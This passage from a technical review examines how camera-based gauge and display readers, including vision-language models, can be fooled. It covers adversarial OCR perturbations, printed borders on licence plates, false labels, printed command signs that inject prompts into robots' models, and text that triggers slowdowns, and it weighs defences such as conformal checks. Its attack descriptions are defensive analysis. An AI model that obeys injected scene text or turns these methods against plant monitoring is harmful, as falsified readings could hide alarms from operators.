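| Refresh flicker | Missing or faint digits, or dark bands | Lu and colleagues used a flickering laser to put stripes in a robot's camera picture |
| Moiré | False stripes across a screen | None found |
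| Glare | Washed-out segments or false bright ones | Hu and Shi used projected light to fool models that name everyday objects |
| Half-turned wheel | Parts of two digits in one window | None found |

A customer who photographs their own water meter could still exploit misreadings without any other equipment, by waiting to take the photo until a wheel is between digits.

In *Semi-Supervised Seven-Segment LED Display Recognition with an Integrated Data-Acquisition Framework*, Xiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a display reader on adversarial examples from a second network so that the reader would cope better with everyday changes in lighting and equipment. This training may also give some protection against attackers, but it doesn't test the reader against an attack.

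### Attacks on text recognition

Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, attacked Tesseract with full knowledge of the program and its parameters. They used the gradient methods already described to make it read words as their opposites, such as "hire" as "fire". Across 16 font styles, Tesseract read between 79% and 97% of the altered pictures as exactly the chosen word. They also altered a picture of a whole email so that Tesseract misread the date, the time and a name.

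The perturbations didn't work on other OCR programs. One of those programs turns every pixel black or white before reading, which removes nearly all of a faint perturbation. Software that reads seven-segment digits by checking each segment usually starts the same way, so it should also resist faint changes, though not a real shadow across a segment.

The perturbations also depended on the surrounding text, because Tesseract reads a line as a sequence. A change that works on one word may fail when the neighbouring letters are different. An attack on a display would probably need a new perturbation whenever the value changed, although a reader that identifies each digit separately wouldn't have that protection.

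Song and Shmatikov got Tesseract to misread one altered word after printing and scanning it. The perturbation had to be about five times as large as in a purely digital attack, and Tesseract rejects many images that noisy.

Two years later, in *FAWA*, Chen, Sun and Xu disguised perturbations as the kind of watermark common behind text. They also had full access to the model, a different OCR program called Calamari. Every attack on their computer-generated English text produced the chosen result. In a Chinese example, the attack aimed to turn a rise of 313,000 barrels in oil imports into one of 3,130,000. In Chinese, those numbers are written as 31.3 and 313 units of ten thousand, so the change only removes a decimal point.

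Two of their other results matter more for instruments. Plain, unoptimised watermarks cut the model's accuracy from 100% to between 7% and 77%, depending on the font. An ordinary label or scratch across a display could plausibly cause similar errors. Moving the optimised watermark slightly to one side, so that it no longer covered the letter it was meant to change, reduced the attack's success rate to between 36% and 45% in four of the five fonts. A mark beside a digit is therefore likely to be much less useful to an attacker than a mark over it.

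Attackers without access to the model have had less success. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on DeepSeek-OCR that used only the text the model returned. The method compares the model's outputs when random noise is added to the picture and when the same noise is subtracted, and repeats this many times to estimate which changes do the most damage. In a pilot study, it caused some severe failures, including repeated and cut-off text, but couldn't make the model output a chosen text. None of the nine pages completed in the untargeted test met the team's standard for success either.

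That standard was very strict for a numeric display. An attack succeeded only if the similarity between the old and new text fell to 0.05 or less, where similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two texts. Changing a reading from 88.0 to 80.0 would count as a failed attack, even though the error could hide an alarm, because three of the four characters still match and the similarity is 0.75.

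*AIRRI* (2026), a project to make documents that people can read but machines can't, reports stronger black-box results. With changes of up to 64 brightness levels per pixel, a quarter of the full range, three OCR programs got about half of the characters wrong on the attacked lines. With changes of up to 16 levels, two of the three were hardly affected. None of these attacks was designed to produce a specific text, so on a display they would be more likely to result in nonsense than in a particular false value.

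### What licence plates show

A licence-plate reader, much like a display reader, has to find a small panel of characters in a larger scene and then read them. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, attacked both steps at once with a printed border around the plate. They had full access to fast-alpr, an open-source reader, and trained the border on 240 photographs of one car. The attack cost less than $100, and commercial AI coding tools wrote all the software.

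The border surrounded the plate without covering it and made the detector more likely to draw its box too wide. Part of the printed pattern then ended up in the crop that went to the text-reading model, where it could interfere with reading the characters. A second version was designed to produce a particular false number, which differed from the real one in only two characters.

In outdoor tests, the first border reduced correct readings by 49% overall and by 60% in full sunlight. The second produced the chosen number in only 13.8% of pictures overall and 17.8% of those taken at dusk. As in the attack on the card-gripping robot arm, causing an error was much easier than choosing one. An earlier white-box attack cited by Kalidasu and Ganapathy shone spots of light onto the plate itself and had a 91.4% success rate for chosen numbers. That agrees with the watermark results, in which patterns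 over the characters worked better than patterns beside them.

At night with a camera flash, the first border backfired and raised correct readings by 35%. The plate reflected the flash but the paper border didn't, so the characters stood out, and the border may have helped the detector find the plate. An LED display produces its own light, so a printed border around it might have little effect in a dim room.

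A display is also harder to attack than a plate because its number changes. An attacker can design a pattern for a plate's one number, but a pattern around a display would have to work for many values. If a fixed camera uses a stored crop around the digits, a border can't widen it. The drone in *Multi-Domain Robot Swarm for Industrial Mapping and Asset Monitoring* uses a model to mask everything outside the number area before OCR. An attacker might be able to widen that mask as Kalidasu and Ganapathy widened the box, but nobody has tested this on an instrument.

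### When the screen shows false data

The gauge-reading software can also read every digit correctly and still report a false value, because the screen is wrong. If the pressure is 8.6 bar and someone has altered the display's software to show 6.2, an accurate gauge reader returns 6.2. An engineer looking at the screen also reads 6.2, and the stored picture matches the log.

Better cameras, models or training can't correct a reading when the display itself shows a false value, because the picture doesn't contain the true one. Stuxnet deceived the operators at Natanz with false readings on their screens, and a camera pointed at those screens would have recorded the same numbers.

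The risk of tampering depends on how the display gets its numbers. A mechanical counter has no software, so an attacker has to tamper with it by hand. A simple panel meter wired directly to a sensor offers few opportunities for a remote attack. A control-room screen, however, displays numbers that may have passed through several networked computers. An attacker who controls one of those computers could falsify many readings at once and make them respond believably when an operator changes a setting.

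Xiang and colleagues call a camera-based reader an "optical data diode" because data can leave the equipment through the camera but nothing can travel back. This helps with old equipment that has no network connection, such as the power supply they studied, because reading it by camera gives attackers no new way in. But the diode protects only the equipment, and if the screen shows a false number, the reader will pass it on. To detect a wrong display, operators need a measurement that doesn't depend on the same sensor or computer.

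## Vision-language models and misleading text in the scene

A single vision-language model (VLM) can read a dial, a level glass or a row of digits without special training for each, which suits an inspection robot that has to read all three on the same round. But a VLM also reads the labels, notes and signs in the picture, so an attacker who can't alter the instrument, the camera or the software may still be able to put up a sign with misleading text.

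### How a general model reads an instrument

A VLM's image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers. A language model combines these with the words of the request and writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If someone asks for the pressure on the example gauge, the model may write "8.6 bar" without first measuring an angle, so an engineer can't always tell how it arrived at the number.

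Google DeepMind's robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 can work in visible steps, a method the company calls agentic vision. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) explains that the model first zooms in on small details, then points to parts of the instrument and runs a short program to estimate proportions and intervals, and finally uses general knowledge to interpret the result. On the example gauge, it might enlarge the dial, mark the needle tip and both ends of the scale, and use the program to interpolate between them.

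In Google DeepMind's own instrument-reading test, published in April 2026, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had a success rate of 23%, compared with 86% for version 1.6. Agentic vision raised version 1.6's rate to 93%, halving its failures. The announcement doesn't state how many pictures the test contained or how close a reading had to be to count as a success, so plant operators can't tell whether the remaining failures were off by one small mark or by half the scale.

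Google has also since shut down the model that scored 93%. Its successor, Gemini Robotics ER 2, came out in July 2026. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports tests on ten types of instrument, including digital displays, rulers and liquid thermometers, and claims the highest accuracy for the new model. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, and Google's developer guide, *Gemini Robotics ER*, give no success rate for instrument reading, so a plant that chose version 1.6 for its score would have to run its own tests on the replacement.

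### Lower scores in other tests

Independent researchers have reported much lower scores. In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on MeasureBench, a set of 2,442 pictures of instruments, about half real and half computer-generated. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the right value and unit for only 30.2% of the real pictures. It got the unit right 96.2% of the time, so nearly all its failures were wrong values. Models typically read the pointer as one small mark too far along or miscounted the marks. Some answers were correct only by luck, as when two mistakes in reading a measuring cylinder cancelled out.

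Other wrong answers seem to have come from a bias towards particular values. One version of the model Qwen2.5-VL answered "10:10" for 73% of the real clock pictures, probably because clocks in advertisements usually show that time. A smaller version tended to answer in multiples of ten. A model with a similar bias might lean towards a gauge's normal value and so hide the abnormal readings that matter most, though nobody has tested this.

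Specialised software didn't do better on unfamiliar instruments. The ETH Zürich gauge reader got the value and unit right on 8.5% of the real dials that Lin and colleagues gave it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.5% on MeasureBench's real dials. Lin's team had first checked that the ETH software worked on its own test pictures.

Wang and colleagues set a stricter standard in DialBench, where a reading could be off by at most 1% of the scale's range. Gemini 2.5 Pro met it for 15.8% of pictures and GPT-5 for 7.8%. Their average errors were 21% and 36% of the range, or 2.1 and 3.6 bar on the example gauge. The team's own model, trained on pictures from the same collection, reached 62.4%. But more than 90% of the pictures in the collection show just six dials, and the team acknowledges that the model does poorly on meters that weren't in its training data.

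Fu and colleagues tested four models on 54 videos of moving scales. To pass, a model needed an average error of at most 5% of the range and a correlation of at least 0.95 between its readings and the true values. Only GPT-5.4 Thinking passed, and only on some videos of one linear gauge. Plots of the other results were often flat or stepped, because a model repeated one value while the pointer moved and then jumped to another. The videos had good light and a good viewing angle, so reading gauges in a plant would probably be harder.

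| Test | Models | Task | What counts as correct | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graesser and Xu | Google's own | Pictures of instruments, number not stated | Not stated | 93% |
| Lin and colleagues | 18 general models | 1,272 real pictures and 1,170 generated ones | A value inside the annotators' interval, with the right unit | 30.2% on real pictures |
| Wang and colleagues | 17 existing models and their own | 2,000 test pictures of pointer meters | Within 1% of the range | 62.4% with training; 15.8% for the better closed model |
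| Fu and colleagues | Four from OpenAI and Google | 54 videos | Average error up to 5% and correlation of at least 0.95 | One model passed, on one gauge |

These scores can't be used to rank the models, because the same answer can be right in one test and wrong in another. Suppose the example gauge shows 8.6 bar and a model answers 8.4. The error is 2% of the range, so DialBench would count it as wrong. MeasureBench would count it as right if the annotators had allowed 0.2 bar either way, and an average error of that size would be within the limit for the videos. People outside Google can't tell how the 93% test would score it.

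The models and pictures also differ. MeasureBench and DialBench tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have probably improved. It is impossible to tell how much of the gap between 30.2% and 93% comes from better models rather than easier pictures or a looser tolerance.

### Text as evidence and text as an instruction

Models in these tests read text much better than needles. Gemini 2.5 Pro read 80.2% of MeasureBench's real digital displays correctly, and all four models that Fu and colleagues tested read a digital clock in the videos almost perfectly. A model that can't tell where a needle points may therefore rely on whatever is printed nearby. This is a guess about gauges, but it is consistent with attacks researchers have carried out on other tasks.

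Most specialised needle readers lack this weakness. Leon-Alcazar and colleagues' networks don't read text, and the ETH Zürich software uses text only to find the scale numbers and the unit. A false number or unit could mislead the ETH software, but written instructions couldn't control what it reports. In a VLM, the picture and the operator's request go into the same language model, which can't reliably distinguish that request from words somebody has stuck to a pipe.

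A false label can give a vision-language model the wrong identity, unit or range for a gauge. If a sticker made the model report 8.6 psi instead of 8.6 bar, software that converted the value to bar would record about 0.6 bar.

A false statement about the reading is harder to defend against, because plants have good reasons to put true ones on gauges. A note might warn that a gauge reads 2.4 bar too high. If the gauge shows 8.6 bar and the note is genuine, the model should report 6.2, but the same correction would hide the alarm if an attacker wrote the note.

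An embedded command tells the model what to answer without making any claim about the gauge. Filtering software might recognise a command by its wording, but a false unit or correction looks like ordinary plant information. The published attacks below used false labels and commands, but none tested a false correction note or used a gauge.

### Labels that override the object

Attacks with false labels often exploit CLIP, a widely used model trained on 400 million pictures and their captions. CLIP turns a picture into a vector u and a phrase into a vector v, then scores how well they match:

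s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The word "cup" printed on paper can raise the score for the phrase "a cup", much as a real cup would. Researchers call the use of such text a typographic attack.

The effect is common, but its size varies a lot between models. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) cites SCAM, a benchmark in which real handwritten labels lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26 percentage points. The drops ranged from under 3 points to 66, so the choice of model could matter as much as any added defence.

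Iranmanesh and Liu tested what happens when a robot acts on such a mistake. In their simulation, a household robot had to find an object and carry it to another place. A sticker with the object's name was closer to the robot's starting point than the object was. The attack succeeded in 40 of 59 attempts (67.8%). The robot picked up the sticker in 37 of the 40, and a knife that stood in front of a sticker in the other three.

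A threshold high enough to reject the sticker would also have rejected the real target. The software accepted an item as the target if its CLIP score was above 0.28. The target and the sticker both scored between 0.28 and 0.30, while other objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25.

The robot's original software doesn't have this weakness. Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to represent other robots that depend on it, and they separately confirmed that stickers could mislead an existing navigation system that uses CLIP. The robot was also unreliable without an attack, completing only 10 of 1,199 tasks. The 59 attempts were those 10 and another 49 in which it failed only at the last step, putting the object down. The 67.8% is therefore better evidence that a false label can affect a robot's later decisions than of how often this would happen in a plant.

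An inspection robot could make a similar mistake when looking for a gauge. If it identifies gauges by their printed tags, a false tag could send it to a neighbouring gauge at 6.2 bar. The model would read that gauge correctly, but the plant would record the value under the wrong name. The household robot stored each label in a map, and in several attempts it left the sticker, explored elsewhere and came back to pick it up because of the stored label. An inspection robot that stores gauge locations could likewise keep visiting the wrong gauge after someone has removed the false tag.

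### Commands on printed signs

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, put printed commands in front of models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Their attacker may know the name of the system but can't see the user's request or try commands out on the real system. The attacker therefore needs a text t that works for many possible requests p:

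maximise over t:  Eₚ [ S( f(x ⊕ t, p), y\* ) ]

Here x ⊕ t is the scene with the text added, f is the model, y\* is the answer the attacker wants, and S measures how close the model's answer is to y\*. The attacker averages over requests, much as the designer of a printed patch averages over viewpoints.

The team tested ten models in simulated streets and homes. The task closest to gauge reading was answering questions about the scene, such as how many traffic lights a street has. The attack succeeded between 20% and 98% of the time on that task, depending on the model and simulator. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the least affected model overall, which the team suspects is because it was worse at reading text in pictures. If so, a newer version that reads better could be less resistant.

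They then mounted a camera on a small ground vehicle and asked six of the models to navigate. Success rates were between 80% and 98%. A paper bag, a book, a poster or a screen could carry the text, and the attack usually still worked at night. It got much weaker when the text was hard to read:

| Condition in the vehicle tests | Easiest setting | Success | Hardest setting | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
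| Distance | 1 metre | 81–99% | 5 metres | 5–36% |
| Viewing angle | Straight on | 67–99% | 60 degrees | 3–31% |
| Blur | Clear | 67–99% | Blurry | 25–55% |

Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to changes in viewpoint, but the results at 60 degrees contradict that. Their measure of success is also generous, because they only check whether the attacker's chosen word appears in the answer. A model that replied "a sign tells me to stop, but I am ignoring it" would count as deceived. This matters less in the navigation tests, where the vehicle's instructions restricted the model to a short list of actions.

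The need for a large sign would probably limit an attacker in a plant. In the simulated streets, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 92% to 8% when the object carrying the text shrank from 13% of the picture's area to 3%. A square sign that covers 13% of a square picture is about 36% as wide as the picture, so it could be as big as the dial, and staff would have a good chance of noticing it. Agentic vision could make the attack harder or easier, because zooming might cut the sign out of the picture or make a small label beside the scale readable.

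Commands designed for a particular robot can succeed even more often. Iranmanesh and Liu cite CHAI, in which researchers optimised both the wording and the appearance of signs and succeeded in more than 87% of tests with real robot vehicles. These vehicles were choosing actions rather than reading gauges, though, and no test has shown how often a sign could make a model report the attacker's chosen pressure while the needle is in plain view. All the models Ling and colleagues tested are several generations old, so the attack success rates they found shouldn't be applied to current models.

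The defence that worked best in their tests was to mask all the text in the picture before passing it to the model. On a gauge, that would also hide the scale numbers and the unit. A plant could store the range and unit in a file instead, but would then lose much of the flexibility for which it chose a VLM. Masking only suspicious words preserved useful text but stopped fewer attacks. Instructing the model to ignore text in the scene also stopped fewer. Masking everything outside the dial might be a reasonable compromise for gauges, though it wouldn't help against a label on the glass.

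### When people and models read different words

An inspector and a model may read different text in the same picture. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 pictures with two overlapping texts, one formed by thin outlines and the other by soft shading behind them. In the example that gave the paper its title, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN".

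Ten volunteers read both texts in 96.0% of the pictures at 512 × 512 pixels. Six models from the GPT-5.6, Gemini 3 and Claude families read between 80.3% and 99.7% of the outlined texts, but none read more than 1% of the shaded ones. Telling the models about the second text hardly helped. In most cases they returned a phrase unrelated to the real one, despite instructions not to guess.

When the team shrank the pictures to 64 × 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared. The volunteers and the models could then read only the shaded text, and the models read 93.7% to 100% of it correctly.

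This experiment tested reading and included no attempt to make the models do anything harmful, but it still raises two concerns for gauges. Someone who checks a sign by eye can't assume that a model reads the same words. The words a model reads can also depend on the resolution, so it might read harmless text in a small overview picture and something different when it zooms in. İncidelen and colleagues used only one style of overlapping text, and they point out that watermarks and stamps also put one text on top of another. A faded scale under a newer label might cause similar problems, but that would need a separate test.

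### Text that delays the reading

Misleading text can do harm by delaying a model's answer, even if it doesn't change the value. A language model takes roughly twice as long to write twice as many tokens, so text that provokes a long chain of reasoning slows it down. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, searched for readable texts that have this effect on models making driving decisions. They assumed an attacker who can't see inside the model but can observe how long it takes to respond.

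Testing every candidate in full would have been slow because the successful ones cause long answers, so the team used the first few words of each answer to predict which texts would cause a delay. They then confirmed the best candidates with complete runs. They tried the resulting texts on three models and 3,000 new road scenes. The most effective one made a model take 6.96 times as long as usual. Printed text in front of a real camera still caused delays of up to 4.74 times.

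If a gauge reading normally takes 5 seconds, a 6.96-fold slowdown would make it take about 35. That hardly matters for a tank checked once a day. But if the pressure is rising by 1 bar a minute, it will rise another 0.5 bar during the extra 30 seconds. A robot that reads 60 gauges in a row would need 35 minutes of computing time instead of 5 if every picture contained text that caused this delay, and it might not finish its round. An investigator could also misjudge when a reading was taken if the log recorded when the answer arrived but not when the camera took the picture.

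A limit on the number of tokens or the waiting time would cap the delay. Whenever the model reached the limit, the reading would be missing, but an operator would at least be able to see that. Such a limit might not reduce accuracy much. Lin and colleagues compared six models with and without extended reasoning and found that it brought little improvement and sometimes made the readings worse. Han and colleagues didn't test gauge requests, which may also be less vulnerable than driving decisions because there is less to reason about.

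### What running code can fix

Agentic vision removes one source of error by having a program do the arithmetic. A model that answers directly can find the right marks and still miscalculate, whereas a program does the arithmetic correctly every time. But the program calculates from points and labels that the model has chosen.

If the model marks the needle tip in the wrong place, the program calculates the wrong pressure even though its arithmetic is correct. If the model misreads the 0–10 bar scale as 0–6 bar, the program reports a pressure of 8.6 bar as 5.16 bar, and the two decimal places make that answer look precise.

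Zooming may help more than the arithmetic. Gemini Robotics ER gives the positions of points on a grid that runs from 0 to 1,000 both across and down the picture. If the dial fills the picture and the needle is 400 grid steps long, moving the tip one step sideways changes the reading by about 0.005 bar, compared with 0.05 bar if the dial takes up only a tenth of the picture's width. The rise from 86% to 93% doesn't show which part of agentic vision was responsible, because the model zoomed, pointed and ran code in the same test. MeasureBench suggests that the main difficulty is seeing the marks. Detailed instructions for reading each type of instrument raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on real pictures only from 30.2% to 31.8%.

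Running code doesn't prevent errors from misleading text either. A false range goes into the program as an ordinary number, and a false correction note could make the model add a line that subtracts 2.4. A command could also make the model replace the program's result when it writes the final answer. A plant could prevent that replacement by taking the value directly from the program. If it also saved the points and labels, an engineer could draw them on the picture and check whether the model had marked the needle.

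Google advises developers who need high precision to ask the model several times and average the results. This reduces random scatter, but not the steady error that a sign or printed patch can cause when it is in view every time. The faster streaming version of Gemini Robotics ER 2, meant for robots that respond in real time, doesn't support code execution, so a developer who switches to it for speed loses the exact arithmetic.

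Fu and colleagues recommend using a VLM to identify the type of instrument and help with calibration, and leaving needle tracking to conventional image processing. A misleading label could still make the VLM choose the wrong scale, but a sign telling the VLM to report 6.2 bar would not affect the software that measures the needle's angle.

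## Detecting a suspect image or reading

Before logging a value, a gauge-reading system can check whether each step of the reading succeeded, whether the dial matches the plant's records, and whether the image resembles those it normally reads well. Engineers designed most of these checks to catch ordinary faults, so an attacker who knows the checks can try to pass them.

### Checking each step

The ETH Zürich software already stops if it finds too few notches or scale numbers. This check catches missing information but not wrong information. *Under pressure* reports that the values the software did produce from angled pictures were off by an average of 246% of the span.

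A stricter check tests whether the marks and numbers form a regular scale. On the example gauge, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 should be 54 degrees apart. RANSAC already discards labels that don't fit. The software could also record how many it discarded, because a scale that fits five labels out of six deserves more trust than one that fits two out of two.

Checking for regular spacing would help with notches too. On gauges unlike those in its training pictures, the ETH software found only 30% of the notches, and 58.3% of the notches it reported didn't match a real one. False notches are unlikely to be evenly spaced, so uneven spacing would be a useful warning that the gauge is unfamiliar. But the check wouldn't catch a false 0–6 bar face, or a dial on which OCR missed every decimal point, because both scales are still regular.

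The software can also compare each reading with the previous one. If the pressure can't physically change by more than 0.5 bar a minute, a drop from 8.6 to 6.2 bar between pictures taken a minute apart must be an error. An attacker can avoid this check by applying a patch that holds the reading near 6.2 bar while the true pressure is still 6.2. The reading then doesn't jump when the patch is applied or when the pressure later rises.

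### Comparing the dial with the plant's records

Plant operators usually know which instrument is at each stop on an inspection route. *PriKMet* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses that knowledge to read meters in electrical substations from drone pictures. The route record supplies the meter's range and the positions of the dial's centre and scale ends, so the neural network only has to find the dial and the pointer. In tests on 200 pictures, 85.5% of the readings were within 5% of the true value. Correcting for the drone's tilt added 1.8 percentage points, or about four pictures, which is too few to be strong evidence that the correction helps. The method works only on circular, clockwise dials with evenly spaced marks.

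The record prevents errors from misread labels, but Chu and colleagues didn't test it as a check for tampering. To detect a changed dial, the software would also have to read the printed range and compare it with the record. The table shows what each method would report on the example gauge when the true pressure is 8.6 bar.

| What has gone wrong | Range from the dial | Range from the record | Do they disagree? |
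|---|---|---|---|
| OCR reads 0–10 as 0–6 | 5.2 bar | 8.6 bar | Yes |
| Someone fits a false 0–6 face | 5.2 bar | 8.6 bar | Yes |
| A new 0–16 gauge, but an old record | 8.6 bar | 5.4 bar | Yes |
| Someone changes the record to 0–6 | 8.6 bar | 5.2 bar | Yes |
| Someone blocks the needle at 7 bar | 7.0 bar | 7.0 bar | No |

If the range OCR reads from a gauge differs from the range on record, the mismatch doesn't show which is right, and most mismatches would probably be OCR mistakes. A plant could therefore calculate readings from the recorded range and use OCR only to check that range periodically. The printed range hardly ever changes, so one clear picture a day would be enough.

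### Comparing repeated readings

A robot can photograph a gauge from several positions and compare the readings. The ETH team suggests this as future work, with the robot moving to wherever it can read the dial best. If the readings differ, as they would if the software had mistaken a mark on the glass for the needle, there is good reason to distrust them.

Agreement among estimates is limited evidence that they are correct. *METRIC-GS* (2026) describes software that estimates the true size of objects in 3D reconstructions by combining several visual cues. Across 47 scenes, disagreement between the cues correlated only moderately with the true error (0.40, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The worst cases were scenes in which the cues agreed on a wrong answer, for instance because they all came from incomplete objects, and no measure of agreement can identify such scenes.

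A bent needle, a turned dial face, or a patch designed to work from many viewpoints would have the same effect on a gauge reader in every picture. Running a second model on the same picture might help a little with detection, because attacks often lose strength on models they weren't designed for, but both models would still be reading the same bent needle.

### Choosing a threshold

Many checks produce a score, such as how far the labels lie from a straight line, and somebody has to set the limit above which an image or reading counts as suspect. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets this limit using examples with known correct answers.

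Suppose an engineer photographs the example gauge nine times and compares the software's readings with the true pressures. In order of size, the errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.40 bar. With n examples and an acceptable share of misses α, the limit is the error at position k in that list:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. If the engineer accepts misses in 20% of cases, k is 8 and the limit is 0.15 bar, so a reading of 8.6 bar becomes a range from 8.45 to 8.75 bar. At 10%, k is 9 and the range widens to between 8.2 and 9.0 bar. At 5%, k is 10, which is more than the number of example pictures, so the engineer would need at least 19.

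The method works because the error in a new picture is equally likely to take any of ten places in the ranking, from below all nine old errors to above them all. It therefore has an 80% chance of falling in the lowest eight places. This holds however the software works, though the range will be wide if it works badly. But every order of the ten pictures must be equally likely, a condition called exchangeability. This is roughly true if the same camera took all ten in similar conditions, but not if the dial was clean in the nine old pictures and dirty in the new one.

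The same calculation can set a limit for an anomaly score, which measures how unusual a picture looks. It uses the scores of known good pictures to find a limit that a chosen share of good pictures, such as 90%, should pass. This controls how often the check rejects a good picture but doesn't guarantee how many bad ones it will catch.

### Sorting inspection videos

Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, applied such limits to videos from a robot's gauge inspections. The team, from Stanford University and the robotics company Field AI, divided the videos into three classes:

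- In a success, the camera has the gauge centred and at a good angle for an accurate reading.
- In a known failure, the gauge is out of view, partly hidden or at too wide an angle, so the reading would be wrong.
- In an anomaly, glare, shadow, blur or poor light prevents a reading.

The method relies on two world models, neural networks that predict the next frame of a video from the current one. The team trained one on 14 videos of successes and the other on 14 videos of known failures. Each model should predict well on videos like those it trained on and badly on others. Software from NVIDIA first compresses each frame into a set of numbers. The best-performing score was the gap between the predicted and actual numbers, with each video scored by its largest gap.

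Write ℓₛ for a video's score from the success model and ℓ_f for its score from the failure model, with conformal limits ηₛ and η_f. The decision rule is:

- success if ℓₛ ≤ ηₛ and ℓ_f > η_f
- known failure if ℓₛ > ηₛ and ℓ_f ≤ η_f
- anomaly if ℓₛ > ηₛ and ℓ_f > η_f

With both limits at 1.0, for example, a video that scores 0.6 on the success model and 1.8 on the failure model is labeled a success, and one that scores 1.5 and 1.8 is labeled an anomaly. The rule gives no label to a video that scores below both limits. The safe choice for a plant that adopted the method would be to treat such videos as suspect.

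The team recorded the videos, each about 10 seconds long, in an office and at an industrial site during one month in 2025. It used 82 calibration videos to set the limits and 135 others for the test. The paper gives a total of 290 videos, but the subsets it lists add up to 257. The table shows how many test videos the method classified correctly when the limits covered different shares of the calibration videos.

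| Class | Test videos | 90% limit | 95% limit | 100% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 45 | 41 (91.1%) | 34 (75.6%) | 4 (8.9%) |
| Known failure | 37 | 34 (91.9%) | 33 (89.2%) | 0 |
| Anomaly | 53 | 48 (90.6%) | 41 (77.4%) | 0 |

In Ho and colleagues' figures for this score, accuracy fell in all three classes as the limits rose, although they say that higher limits reduce accuracy on anomalies and improve it on the other two. Accuracy probably fell in all three because the rule gives no label to a video that scores below both limits, and more videos score below both as the limits rise.

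The results at the 90% limit are encouraging for so little training data. The two models' separate scores show that the method misclassified five anomalies. Two looked like known failures and three got no label, so none passed as a success. The paper doesn't show whether any of the three misclassified failures passed as a success, which would matter far more to a plant than a success mistaken for a failure.

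Accuracy is likely to be lower elsewhere for two reasons. The test used so few videos that the true rate for each class could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 96%. The team also tried seven scores and three limits on the same test videos and recommended the best combination, which tends to inflate the measured accuracy. Another score, Mahalanobis distance, detected every anomaly, but the team distrusts it because it seemed to fit the calibration videos too closely.

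At the 95% limit, the method's scores crossed the limits an average of 1.8 to 3.5 seconds before a human observer noticed what was happening. Acting on the first crossing would be risky, because anomalies tended to cross the failure model's limit about 0.7 seconds before the success model's, and during that time the rule would classify them as successes.

Finally, the team tried the method on a Spot robot with several gauges in an office. After a success, the robot waited for the command to go to the next gauge. After a known failure, it recorded the gauge and returned to it at the end of the round. After an anomaly caused by a distant, blurry gauge, it zoomed in and tried again. Each classification took about three minutes, mostly because the models ran on a remote computer, so the warning no longer came early. The team gives no accuracy figures for this trial.

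None of the tests involved an attack. The method checks whether the camera has a good view, not whether the reading is correct, and the camera can have a perfect view of a false dial face or a blocked needle. A sticker might look unfamiliar enough to raise the score, but it might also go unnoticed, because an object that stays still is easy to predict from one frame to the next.

### Why the guarantee fails under attack

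Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the conformal guarantee may not hold, because lighting, equipment and operators change after calibration. They suggest monitoring for these changes and recalibrating. An attacker is a harder problem, because the attacker deliberately chooses a new image that causes a large error in the reading.

In the example, the calibrated range was the reading plus or minus 0.15 bar. If a perturbation makes the software return 6.2 bar when the needle is at 8.6, the software reports a range of 6.05 to 6.35 bar. This range is no wider than usual, even though the true value is far outside it.

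Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, show that imperceptible changes to test pictures can drastically reduce how often the result includes the right answer. They work with classifiers, so the result is a set of possible categories instead of a range. A gauge reader that chooses among 360 one-degree categories could use the same approach, with a set of possible needle angles. Their repaired guarantee is:

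Pr[ y ∈ C(x̃) for every x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ r ] ≥ 1 − α

Here y is the right answer, x is the original picture, x̃ is the altered one, and C is the set. The guarantee covers every alteration up to an overall size r. The method adds random noise to the picture many times and counts how often each category still scores high enough. That count can't change much when the picture changes only a little, so the method can allow for the worst case. Earlier methods needed about 10,000 noisy copies per picture to keep the sets reasonably small, while this one needed about 150 on a standard collection of small images. The sets are still larger than without the protection, and a visible sticker would usually exceed r. For users who want small sets, the method in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) leaves the sets as they are and calculates how far the guarantee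 could fall for an attack of any given size.

Another option is to calibrate on attacked pictures. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, aimed for sets of possible answers that contain the right one 90% of the time. Calibrating with perturbations of one chosen strength kept the rate between 88% and 92% for a range of attack strengths around that one. Stronger attacks push the rate below 88%, and weaker ones leave the sets larger than necessary. A plant can't know in advance how strong an attack will be. The experiments also used only single-step attacks, which are much weaker than attacks that take many steps.

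An attacker may not need a false value. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that a perturbation can leave the right answer in a model's prediction set while making the set too large to be useful. On a gauge, a reading of "between 1 and 9 bar" could be true but too wide to show that the pressure had reached an alarm level.

### When a blocked view is dangerous

Ho and colleagues don't consider anomalies such as glare or blur unsafe, because the robot then produces no reading and no one receives a wrong value. This reasoning depends on three assumptions, each of which can be false.

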